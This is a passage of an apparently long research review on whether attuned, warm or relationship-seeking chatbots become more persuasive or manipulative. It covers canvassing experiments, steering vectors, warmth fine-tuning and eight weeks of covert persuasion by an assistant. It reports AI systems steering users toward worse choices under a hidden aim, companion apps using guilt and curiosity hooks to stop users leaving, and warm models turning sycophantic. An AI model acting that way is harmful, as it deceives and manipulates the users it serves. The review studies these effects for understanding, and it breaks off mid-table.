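Psychologists have asked a similar question about people. In *The Jekyll and Hyde of Emotional Intelligence*, Stéphane Côté and colleagues (2011) tested whether knowing how to manage emotions goes with better behaviour, worse behaviour or both.

In the first study, participants answered questions about how central kindness and compassion were to their identity. Each then chose how many points to take from a shared pool. Taking more improved a person's chance of winning a lottery, but there would be no lottery if everyone took the maximum. People who cared more about being kind behaved more generously, and this link was stronger among those who knew more about managing emotions.

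The second study measured Machiavellianism, a cynical and manipulative attitude to others, with items such as "anyone who completely trusts anyone else is asking for trouble". Participants also reported whether they had done things such as publicly embarrassing someone at work. More Machiavellian participants reported treating their coworkers worse, and again the link was stronger among those who knew more about managing emotions. "Emotional intelligence is not character," Côté said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*.

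The same knowledge thus seems to help people do whatever they were already inclined to do. This fits with a wider review, *Does Emotional Intelligence have a “Dark” Side?* (Davis and Nichols, 2016), which found that the harmful effects of emotional intelligence were often indirect and seemed to depend on the person's existing traits.

The evidence is limited because embarrassing a coworker is not persuasion. Both studies also looked at associations, so they can't show that teaching a Machiavellian person about emotions would make him worse. *Putting ‘Emotional Intelligences’ in Their Place* adds that such studies leave out an intermediate step, whether people used their knowledge to regulate emotions.

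Ability and motive are partly linked in people, too. In a meta-analysis, Miao, Humphrey and colleagues (2018) found a correlation of −.29 between emotional intelligence and Machiavellianism. People with higher emotional intelligence are therefore somewhat less manipulative on average, although a correlation of that size allows for many exceptions.

A language model's training and instructions play a role similar to a person's character. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, the same model steered people toward worse choices once the researchers gave it a hidden aim. By contrast, in an example from Sofroniew and colleagues, a user asked Claude for ways to increase engagement among young, lower-income players who spent heavily on a game's chance-based features. Claude recognized that these players were vulnerable, which someone exploiting them would also need to know, and refused to help.

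Even if attunement and persuasion share an ability, a more attuned model need not be more manipulative. It would be better able to influence users, but how it used that ability would depend on its aims. Those aims may be easier to replace than a person's. A company can give a well-trained chatbot a new aim in a paragraph of instructions, whereas a kind counsellor who takes a job in sales still has her scruples. Whether the chatbot follows the instructions depends on how firmly it has been trained to refuse.

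### The missing study

The most direct test of the shared-ability argument would measure empathy and persuasion in the same models, and no published study seems to have done this. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) comes closest to providing the empathy measurements, but it does not appear to have measured persuasion. It gave several models tests of emotional understanding and found large differences. On one test of recognizing emotions in images, GPT-4o scored 0.83 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.40.

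The missing study would take the least work if it started from existing persuasion scores. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how persuasive 19 models were in political conversations, and researchers could test those models for attunement if the models are still available. With only 19 models, though, the correlation between persuasiveness and attunement would have to reach about .46 to be statistically significant, compared with about .33 for 35 models, the number in the inference game.

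The study should measure attunement by what models do in conversation rather than by self-report. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) found that, among 968 people, self-reported empathy explained at most 0.4% of the variation in how empathically they communicated. Asking models to rate their own empathy would probably be no more informative. Judges could rate whether each reply fits the person's feelings and serves their interests, without giving credit for generic warmth.

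Even a strong correlation between attunement and persuasion might not mean that one ability serves both, because more capable models tend to do better at most tasks. If attunement and persuasion each correlated at .7 with general capability, they would correlate at .49 (.7 × .7) with each other even if they had nothing else in common. To account for this, researchers would have to compare models of similar general capability, or train one model for attunement and test its persuasiveness before and after.

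Steering offers a more precise test. Researchers could suppress a model's estimate that a user is lonely, then measure how well it comforts her and how well it promotes something harmless, such as a free exercise class. If both got worse but its answers to unrelated questions did not, the two abilities would seem to depend on the same estimate. If only the comforting got worse, the model must be persuading her in some other way, and developers would have more reason to hope they could improve one ability without the other.

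## Whether feeling heard makes people easier to persuade

Attunement could help a persuader even if it reveals nothing useful about the other person, because people who feel heard may trust the listener more and become less defensive. In the best test of this idea so far, professional canvassers talked with 1,485 Americans about immigration. Participants thought better of canvassers who listened well, but those canvassers were no more persuasive. Experiments with warm or emotional chatbots have mostly had similar results, though nearly all involved a single short conversation.

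### Why listening might help a persuader

Kalla and Broockman (2020) argue in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* that people resist persuasion partly to protect their self-image. Changing your mind means admitting you were wrong, and giving way to a stranger can feel like being manipulated. Both are less threatening when the persuader asks for someone's view and doesn't condemn it. The persuader may also get people to argue aloud against their own view, and people are less inclined to reject a conclusion they reached themselves.

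Listening might also have no effect on persuasion, or even backfire. Someone who has just explained her opinion to an attentive stranger may come away surer of it. Listening may also make people think harder about what the persuader says, which helps a good argument but hurts a weak one. Motivational interviewers reduce the risk of strengthening the client's existing view by drawing out mainly the client's reasons for changing, but a listener who accepts whatever the other person says does not.

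### Canvassers who listened and exchanged stories

Kalla and Broockman ran three field experiments in which 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 American voters. The first took place in Tennessee and California before the 2018 midterm elections, and dealt with unauthorized immigrants. Canvassers knocked on doors unannounced and had one of three conversations, chosen at random:

- In the full version, the canvasser asked for the voter's view, then the two exchanged stories. The canvasser talked about an immigrant she knew, or about herself if she was one, and asked about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion. She listened without judging, then corrected common misconceptions and argued for more welcoming policies.
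- The abbreviated version left out the exchange of stories but kept the corrections and arguments.
- The placebo version was a one-minute chat about something else.

The voters had already joined a seemingly unrelated series of online surveys, which measured their attitudes for up to six months afterwards. The full conversation improved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations on average compared with the placebo, which would move a typical voter from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The average share of inclusive policies that voters strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%. These figures include people who ended the conversation soon after opening the door, so the effect on those who stayed was larger. The abbreviated conversation had no detectable effect.

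The full version's listening, its stories from both sides, or its greater length (11 minutes on average, compared with 5) could explain the result. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that their experiments cannot isolate a mechanism. They also point out that an earlier study of theirs, in which conversations in South Florida reduced prejudice against transgender people, did not vary the listening or the stories.

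Their second experiment gave a hint that voters did not need to tell their own stories. In one version, canvassers showed voters a video of a transgender woman describing how a restaurant manager had tried to make her use the men's restroom. These canvassers told no stories of their own and asked for none, yet prejudice still fell. But they were still supposed to be non-judgmental, so the experiment could not show what would happen without good listening.

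### Separating the listening from the story

Kalla and Broockman later tested the listening separately, with two colleagues. Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025), in *Listen for a change?*, had trained professional canvassers hold video conversations of about ten minutes with members of the public. The canvassers were confederates, meaning that they were secretly working for the researchers. The subject was whether unauthorized immigrants should qualify for the lower university fees that states charge their own residents, according to Hebrew University's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?*

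For each conversation, the researchers randomly decided whether the canvasser would tell a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether she would practise high-quality, non-judgmental listening. The four resulting groups experienced both, only the story, only the listening, or neither. The researchers measured attitudes immediately after the conversation and again five weeks later.

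With all four groups, they could measure how much the story changed attitudes with and without good listening. Suppose the story moved people by five points on its own and by eight when the canvasser also listened well. The extra three points would be how much listening added to the story's persuasive effect. This calculation was impossible in Kalla and Broockman's earlier experiment because no group heard the stories without the listening.

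The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and these effects lasted for the full five weeks. When canvassers listened well, participants thought better of them, were less defensive and thought more about the conversation. These changes were supposed to make people easier to persuade, but the story was just as effective without them.

So the canvassers achieved a large part of attunement, and the good opinion that comes with it, without becoming detectably more persuasive. The result is especially credible because two of the researchers had earlier argued that listening helps. Santoro and colleagues also varied the listening separately from the message, whereas the slowed-down AI tested by Hackenburg and colleagues both made people feel less understood and gave them less information.

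The experiment may still have missed a small benefit. Santoro and colleagues describe it as well powered, but it takes far more people to show that listening strengthens a story than to show that the story works. With about 370 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance, by a rough calculation, of detecting a boost from listening of about 0.3 standard deviations. If participants' earlier answers explained 70% of the variation in their later ones, it could have detected a boost of about 0.16 with the same probability. In the 2018 doorstep conversations, the difference between the full and abbreviated versions was only about 0.06. Detecting a boost that small would take about 10,000 people, even if earlier answers predicted later ones that well.

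The story was also about an undocumented immigrant regardless of what the participant had said. The experiment therefore tested whether listening builds trust that makes people easier to persuade, not whether a persuader can use what she hears to choose a better message. For example, a canvasser who learned that someone's grandfather had arrived without papers might have used that to choose a more persuasive story.

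On immigration and school education, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* compared a chatbot that used motivational interviewing, which draws people out, with one that argued directly. Among people who started with the same general outlook, the differences between the treatments were generally not significant. The motivational interviewing groups had only 51 to 159 people each, so the study could have missed modest differences. But the results give no sign that drawing people out is a powerful technique for a political chatbot.

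The canvassing results may seem to conflict with the finding that facts make chatbots persuasive, because in the 2018 experiment arguments alone had no effect and stories seemed to make the difference. This may be because a canvasser can fit only a few facts into five minutes, while a chatbot can present dozens. The studies also measured different things, since the canvassers were trying to reduce a long-standing prejudice and the chatbots were mostly arguing about policy. In both cases, though, what the persuader said seems to have mattered more than attentive listening.

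### A warm assistant that argued against experts

It is much easier to make a chatbot warm than to make it listen well, and warmth may do even less for persuasion. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the UK to imagine a city that planned to build a flood barrier. In the scenario, experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an AI assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

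The assistant made the same arguments to everyone, but its style varied in two ways. In the warm version, it praised the user's question and added emojis. In the tailored version, it said it would explain things using the person's job, studies or hobbies, then drew analogies from them.

The neutral, untailored assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or tailoring alone weakened this effect by about seven points. When the assistant was both warm and tailored, the effect was 3.6 points weaker than the neutral, untailored assistant's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

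The evidence that warmth makes an assistant less persuasive is weak. The study was too small to detect effects of this size reliably, and the results only just reached statistical significance. The effects of warmth alone and tailoring alone also stopped being significant when Yazan and colleagues controlled for the length and readability of the answers. Warmth reduced the assistant's effect by less than two points when averaged over the tailored and untailored versions. It is safer to conclude that praise and emojis did not make the assistant noticeably more persuasive.

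The participants' decisions were even less sensitive to style. Among those who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, depending on the version. Yazan and colleagues call this reliance and detected no difference between the versions, though the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. It also had no group that reconsidered the budget without hearing the counterarguments, so some people might have changed their decision anyway. But only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it, which suggests that the assistant's arguments did influence decisions.

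This was a poor test of feeling heard, because the warm assistant didn't respond to anything the user felt. Praising every question is closer to flattery than to attunement. Participants noticed the extra warmth, but it did not detectably increase their trust, perhaps because they already found the neutral assistant fairly warm. Good listening, by contrast, did improve opinions of the canvassers. (Training a model to be warm raises a separate problem, because it can make the model less accurate.)

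Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found a different result for tailoring. They asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks as investments, discuss them with an AI that favoured one ranking, and rank them again. For some participants, the AI adapted its speaking style to their personalities, which did not reliably change their rankings. For others, it adapted the emphasis of its arguments to their circumstances and values. This increased the share of people who changed their ranking, from 35.0% to 59.2%, and moved rankings toward the one the AI favoured.

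The two kinds of tailoring may explain the disagreement. Comparing a flood barrier to a balance sheet gives an accountant no new reason to oppose the budget. But someone who cares most about security may have a reason to prefer a steady stock, and an AI that knows this can emphasize that reason. The AI in the stock experiment gave everyone the same evidence and recommendation, so changing the emphasis was apparently enough.

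Participants who received the adapted arguments did not rate the AI as more likeable, trustworthy or correct. The AI still gained influence, whereas the canvassers had gained only people's good opinion. The stock experiment had only 60 people in each of its four groups, so it needs repeating. Still, a company that monitored only how much users liked its chatbot could miss an increase in its influence. The reverse can also happen with AI. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people discussed in groups how to allocate money to charity. They preferred having an AI facilitator, although it did not significantly improve agreement within the groups.

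### Emotional language and charity donations

Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose*, tested emotional style in fundraising, where it seems more likely to matter because donors often give out of sympathy. They had 344 people talk to a chatbot that asked for donations to an animal charity in either optimistic or pessimistic language. People trusted the optimistic chatbot more, felt closer to it and thought it more competent, but they did not give more. Participants who saw a happy or distressing picture before the conversation gave less than those who saw no picture.

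The follow-up, *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), tested eight versions of a chatbot that asked 360 people to support a fictional wildlife charity. Each version was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. After three minutes of conversation, each participant decided how much of an imaginary €10 to donate. Donations did not differ significantly among the eight versions. The emotional chatbots raised no more than the rational ones, and participants considered the emotional ones less competent.

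In this experiment, people who trusted the chatbot more gave more. Each extra point of trust was associated with another €0.97 in donations, and each extra point of perceived competence with another €0.92. But making a chatbot sound more trustworthy may not raise more money. The pessimistic chatbots lowered trust by 0.22 points and perceived competence by 0.37. If trust and competence caused donations at those rates, the pessimistic chatbots should have raised about €0.55 less per person. They raised slightly more, though that could be chance. Perhaps generous people think better of whoever is asking, or pessimism increased donations in some other way that made up for the lost trust.

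The same problem affects empathy for the cause, which predicted donations even more strongly but did not differ significantly among the eight versions. So the experiment can't show whether a chatbot that increased empathy would raise more money.

Some of the differences between the chatbots were also hard to notice. In a separate check, fewer than half of the people who talked to the pessimistic, rational versions recognized them as rational. And imaginary money is easy to give away, so these donations may not reflect what people would do with their own.

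Emotion may have more effect when it is part of the story. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes research on appeals for a fictional girl with a serious illness, told in the first or third person by a human or an AI fundraiser. The AI seemed to do best with the first-person version. The researchers suggest that such a story feels intimate, and that people are less suspicious of it when an AI tells it. The studies measured intentions to donate rather than donations. They also varied how the fundraiser told the story, but did not test whether it paid attention to the donor's feelings.

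### What short conversations can settle

The canvassing experiment is good evidence that ten minutes of being listened to doesn't make people much more receptive to a stranger's message. It is weaker evidence on whether listening makes people more likely to hear the message at all, because participants had agreed to a conversation and had little reason to leave early. On a doorstep, someone who feels judged can shut the door, and a chatbot user can close the app. Listening might therefore increase a persuader's influence by keeping people in the conversation, even if it makes each argument no more convincing.

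Trust may also matter more when people can't judge a message for themselves. A listener can decide whether a story about an immigrant is moving without knowing much about the person telling it. But the woman who asks at one in the morning whether to renew her subscription may have no way to check a chatbot's claim that people in her position usually regret cancelling. She may be more inclined to believe it if the chatbot has just been kind to her. None of these experiments involved a lonely or distressed person asking for advice about their own life.

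Repeated conversations could also change the answer, because users may come to trust a chatbot and confide in it more over time. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, gave 13 people exercise coaching over WhatsApp for six weeks. Each participant used three versions of a chatbot that differed in empathy. The most empathetic version looked for remarks such as "I could have done better" and replied to them much as a health professional might.

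Participants struggled to tell the versions apart, and often rated the one without empathy as more engaging and useful. But with the more empathetic versions, average daily steps increased more and people's intention to follow the chatbot's advice grew faster. With only 13 people, one or two who happened to have an active fortnight could have produced much of the difference in steps. The participants were also being coached toward exercise, so the result may not apply to a chatbot with a goal of its own.

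A better test would repeat the canvassing experiment with a chatbot over several weeks. Researchers would again vary the listening and the persuasive message separately, and would let the chatbot use what it had learned about a participant in only some of the conversations. They could then measure how much influence came from trust and how much from a better-chosen message. They would also need to record who stopped replying, since listening might work partly by keeping people in the conversation. Paying canvassers to talk to 10,000 people would be prohibitively expensive, but chatbot experiments have already reached more than 70,000.

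## Weeks of conversation with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

Ten minutes with a good listener did not make people easier to persuade, but attachment may take longer to form. In the largest experiment on this, UK adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for a month. Those whose chatbot acted like a friend felt better understood, and were sadder when the conversations ended, than those whose chatbot acted distant. Their mental health did not improve. The researchers have not published their results on whether these people also became easier to persuade. Research on companion apps and on covert political argument partly answers that question.

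### Setting relationship-seeking like a dose

A relationship-seeking chatbot invites a bond with the user, for example by simulating emotion, disclosing things about itself or saying that it missed the user. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used a steering vector to control how much of this behaviour each participant received. The vector is a list of numbers that they added to or subtracted from the activations in one layer of a language model. This replaces the activations *h* with *h* + λ*v*, where *v* is the vector and λ is the dose.

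A positive dose makes the reply friendlier, a negative dose makes it colder, and a dose of 0 leaves the model as it was.

To find the right vector, the researchers used about 15,900 pairs of replies written by language models. In each pair, one reply sought a relationship and the other avoided one. Training changed only the vector, and judged it by how it altered the probability of each reply:

*m* = log(*p*′(seeking) / *p*(seeking)) − log(*p*′(avoiding) / *p*(avoiding))

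Here *p* is the probability that the original model gives a reply, and *p*′ is its probability with the vector applied. If adding the vector doubles the probability of the seeking reply and halves the probability of the avoiding reply, *m* is 0.69 + 0.69, or about 1.39. Training pushed *m* up when the vector was added and down when it was subtracted, so the same vector can make the model more or less relationship-seeking.

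A written instruction can also make a chatbot friendly, but users can override it by asking for a different style. When simulated users asked for one partway through a conversation, models with only an instruction shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

The vector changed sycophancy as well as friendliness. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than the main experiment used. Some of the effects on users may therefore come from the chatbot agreeing with them more.

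### What changed over four weeks

The main trial enrolled 2,028 adults, who talked to a version of the open model Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes each weekday. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of five doses, from −1 to 1. They also randomized whether people discussed their emotional lives or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

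At first, people found the relationship-seeking chatbots (doses of 0.5 and 1) more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (−0.5 and −1), by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking chatbots slightly less engaging than before and the relationship-avoiding ones more so.

Attachment did not fade in the same way. The researchers measured separation distress by asking people how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. It averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking chatbots. It rose over the month in every group, and slightly faster among people who used those chatbots. The table shows how relationship-seeking and the choice of topic affected other ratings, also in points out of 100.

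| Rating | Seeking vs avoiding a relationship | Emotional vs political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging, average over the month | +7.4 | +0.6 (could be chance) |
| Helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) | −4.3 |
| Felt understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relied on the chatbot | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfortable disclosing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

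Relationship-seeking mainly changed how people saw the chatbot, while how much they relied on it and disclosed to it depended more on the topic. Someone who discusses her marriage with a chatbot every day will probably tell it more than someone who discusses rail fares, even if the chatbot is reserved. The topic's effect also grew over time, and its effect on disclosure more than doubled between the first week and the fourth.

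These comparisons are between friendly chatbots and unusually cold ones. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the median 2025 model behaved like their own model at a dose of about 0.28. Few people would use a chatbot at a dose of −1, so making an ordinary chatbot somewhat friendlier may have a smaller effect than the table suggests.

It could still be enough to matter, because engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of about 0.5 and fell again at 1. The researchers checked that the model was still coherent at the highest dose, so they think its excessive displays of emotion and claims of human experience put people off. A company that tried to maximize attachment would therefore aim for a chatbot only a little friendlier than the typical one of 2025, and its users might not notice anything unusual.

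Relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood slightly, by 2.5 points, just after a conversation, but a month of using them had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). A comparison with the single-session trial suggests that political conversation may have helped a little and that emotional conversation neither helped nor harmed, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) also found no significant effect on social health or relationships over 21 days.

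Kirk and colleagues see signs of dependency in the 23% of their participants who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. But they measured wanting only by the question about sadness, and most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Participants may have been sorry that a daily routine was ending, which is very different from being dependent on it.

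The behavioural evidence was also mixed. At the end of the study, participants could leave or stay, unpaid, to say goodbye to their chatbot. 44% said goodbye, and the odds were twice as high after a month as after a single session. People said goodbye most often to moderately friendly chatbots, but many also said goodbye to the coldest one, so relationship-seeking made no clear difference on average.

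### Memory made little difference

In the UK trial, letting the chatbot remember its users had almost no effect on how engaging they found it, and none on their health. It made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend (by 3 points), a much smaller increase than the friendly manner produced. Participants did notice the memory, rating how well the chatbot seemed to remember them at 84 out of 100 with it and 33 without.

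One reason may be that friendliness makes a chatbot seem to remember the user. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking one rated it 13 points more personalized. This agrees with the evidence that chatbots can seem attuned without knowing much about the user.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of personal information more directly in *Tailored to you*. For five days, 992 people talked with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day about their relationships with other people. The chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations in one group, a profile based on a long questionnaire in another, and neither in the third. People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot each day, but those whose chatbot had either kind of information felt no closer than those whose chatbot had neither.

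After the last session, participants listed unusual uses for a household object, with suggestions from the AI, some of which were impossible. They believed that their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers. The groups accepted similar numbers of impossible suggestions, so personal information did not make people follow the AI blindly. Participants whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions. They also disclosed more about themselves as the days went by, according to a count of what they wrote, although they did not report doing so.

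These last two results came from exploratory tests that weren't corrected for the number of comparisons, so they could easily be due to chance. If they are right, memory may influence people slowly, by leading them to reveal more than they realize. But after the first session, people with either kind of personalized chatbot were less inclined to take its advice than people with the ordinary one. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know you before you are acquainted may feel presumptuous. However, the memory group's chatbot had no information about its users on the first day and had only been told to personalize its replies. Those instructions may have made its advice slightly worse.

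### Whether attachment became influence

A chatbot can use a person's attachment, disclosures and reliance to influence them. But a person can be sad that a conversation has ended without having been persuaded by the chatbot's arguments about, for example, housing policy.

The closest published measure of influence in the UK trial is reliance, a score that combined whether people wished they could discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and whether they had used its information or acted on its advice. Relationship-seeking raised this score by less than 3 points. People may also have acted on advice they had asked for and benefited from, which is influence an attuned chatbot ought to have.

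Kirk and colleagues did collect the data needed to study persuasion. In the political conversations, the chatbot argued for a policy, and participants rated their support for it before and after. Every week, the researchers also tested whether the chatbot could change people's views on moral dilemmas, persuade them to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, and make them more willing to stay in the study. The paper includes none of these results. The researchers plan to report them in a separate paper, which does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

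Those results would show whether the same arguments become more persuasive as a chatbot becomes friendlier, and whether this takes weeks to develop. Sycophancy may make them hard to interpret. Users may trust a friendlier chatbot more, but it may also give in more quickly when they disagree, and the two effects could cancel out. To separate these effects, the researchers would need to check how firmly each version argued its case.

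In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about work at the UK AI Security Institute, Gausen classed persuasion and relationship-seeking as separate capabilities but warned, without testing the idea, that a system might use rapport to persuade more effectively. In the wildlife charity experiment, Genç and colleagues found that people gave about €1 more of their imaginary €10 for each point closer they felt to the chatbot. Like the link between trust and donations in the same experiment, this is only a correlation.

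### Messages that arrive at goodbye

Companion apps can use attachment to keep people from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, chatting for four exchanges and then saying goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used some form of emotional manipulation, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never used any.

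Two of the researchers classified the replies. The most common kind suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the chatbot would suffer or hinted at something the user would miss. The audit cannot show whether the companies intended this. They might have written it into the chatbots' instructions, or the models might have learned it from romantic fiction or from training that rewarded long conversations. But Flourish shows that a chatbot can offer users emotional support without pressuring them to stay.

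To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 US adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies. Participants could then leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that replied that way. The table combines the results of both experiments.

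| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages from the user | Further seconds | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint at something the user will miss | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Refusal to let the user go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Plea not to abandon the chatbot | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

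When people said goodbye, the chatbot hinted that it had more to say: "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Many people asked what it was. De Freitas and colleagues describe the increase in engagement as up to 14 times, which seems to refer to the number of messages after the hint. The same reply kept people in the conversation about six times as long, or 82 seconds more. The relative increase is large partly because almost nobody stays after a neutral farewell.

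Much of the extra engagement was reluctant. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 75% the user said again that they were leaving. About 43% of users were polite, and 15% objected or expressed discomfort. The share who objected or expressed discomfort rose to 33% when the chatbot pretended to grab the user's arm, and to 21% when it said it existed only for them. One user replied, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

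Statistical analysis linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, but not to enjoyment or guilt. So the guilt-inducing replies kept people chatting, but apparently not by making them feel guilty. This may be because the participants had met the chatbot only 15 minutes earlier. Someone who has talked to a companion chatbot every night for a year might react differently to the same replies.

Hinting at something the user would miss worked best and caused the least resentment. People recognized the hint as somewhat manipulative, but they were no more inclined to quit an app that used it than one that said a plain goodbye. A company that watched only for complaints and cancellations would drop the pleas and the grabbing but might well keep the hint.

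None of this needed much understanding of the user. Everyone in a group received the same reply, and in a further experiment with 1,160 people the hint worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15. The chatbot influenced people by detecting when they wanted to leave and sending a message that would make almost anyone hesitate. It could still do this if developers removed everything about the person from the user model except their wish to leave.

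### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether an AI assistant could change people's opinions, which is harder than delaying them for a minute. The researchers built a general-purpose assistant and paid registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, during which the voters came to trust the assistant slightly more, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

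For one group, the assistant argued for eight weeks against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It had instructions to raise the subject only when it would seem natural, such as in a conversation about jobs. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant. At the end, people in one of these groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

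The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the covert effect corresponds to about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open effect to about 21 points.

Much of the difference comes from how seldom basic income came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's app, but by the end 40% had still never seen the assistant mention it. Adjusting for this only doubles the estimate, to 0.068. When the assistant did raise basic income, it wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

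The timing of the measurements also favours the open conversation, because participants answered the final questions immediately after it, while the covert group might have seen their last argument weeks before. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099, though this comparison is not randomized. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as the effect of the policy conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, it would shrink from 0.36 to about 0.05 over several months, close to the effect of the covert arguments. It might fade less, since about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks in a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which the assistant praised social media.

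The covert group found their assistant slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than people with the ordinary assistant did, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it about as much and used it about as often, so any commercial penalty would have come later.

The experiment is a weak test of whether a bond helps a persuader. People who trusted the assistant beforehand moved by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also did not vary how friendly the assistant was, and few people have strong feelings about a tool they use for planning trips.

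A companion app would also find a chance to persuade far more easily. The covert assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, even with the added prompts. De Freitas and colleagues examined three sets of real conversations and found explicit goodbyes in between 12% and 23% of them, with the share above half in some of the longest ones. A subscription app also has a record of when each subscription runs out. The woman who writes at one in the morning has brought up renewal herself, so the chatbot does not have to steer the conversation toward it or hide that it is giving advice.

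## Fine-tuning models to be warm

When Kirk and colleagues steered a chatbot to seek relationships, it became more sycophantic as well as friendlier. Ordinary training can have the same side effect. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) fine-tuned five language models to sound warmer. The warm models made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs, especially when users said they were sad. A user's mood therefore changed the content of the answers, but this was not targeted persuasion, because the models were deferring to users rather than steering them. Later experiments suggest that the side effect depends largely on the training data.

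### Rewriting conversations in a warmer style

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. Ibrahim and colleagues picked 1,617 of them, balanced across several kinds of request, and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies with more empathy, informal language and validation. They instructed GPT-4o to preserve the exact meaning and factual accuracy of each reply, and checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the new style to Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o.

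To score warmth, they used a measure that relies on GPT-2, a small and much older model. It compares how probable a reply would be coming from a friend with how probable it would be coming from a stranger:

warmth = log *P*(reply | "My friend said") − log *P*(reply | "The stranger said")

A reply that is twice as probable from a friend scores log 2, or about 0.69. The full measure also uses other relationships, such as a mentor on the warm side and an examiner on the cold side. Scores rose sharply over the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models at that point. Human raters also found these models' replies warmer than the original models' replies.

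A reply can sound like a friend without responding well to what someone feels. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate the empathy of different replies to the same question. The warmth measure agreed with people about which reply was more empathetic only 31% of the time, while GPT-4o agreed with them 78% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 80%. The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues therefore tests a warm style, which is only part of attunement.

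### Where the errors rose

The models answered questions on medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in their own words, and GPT-4o graded the answers. In some versions of each question, the user also mentioned an emotion, their relationship with the chatbot or how much was at stake. In others, the user suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the original models.

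| Questions | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
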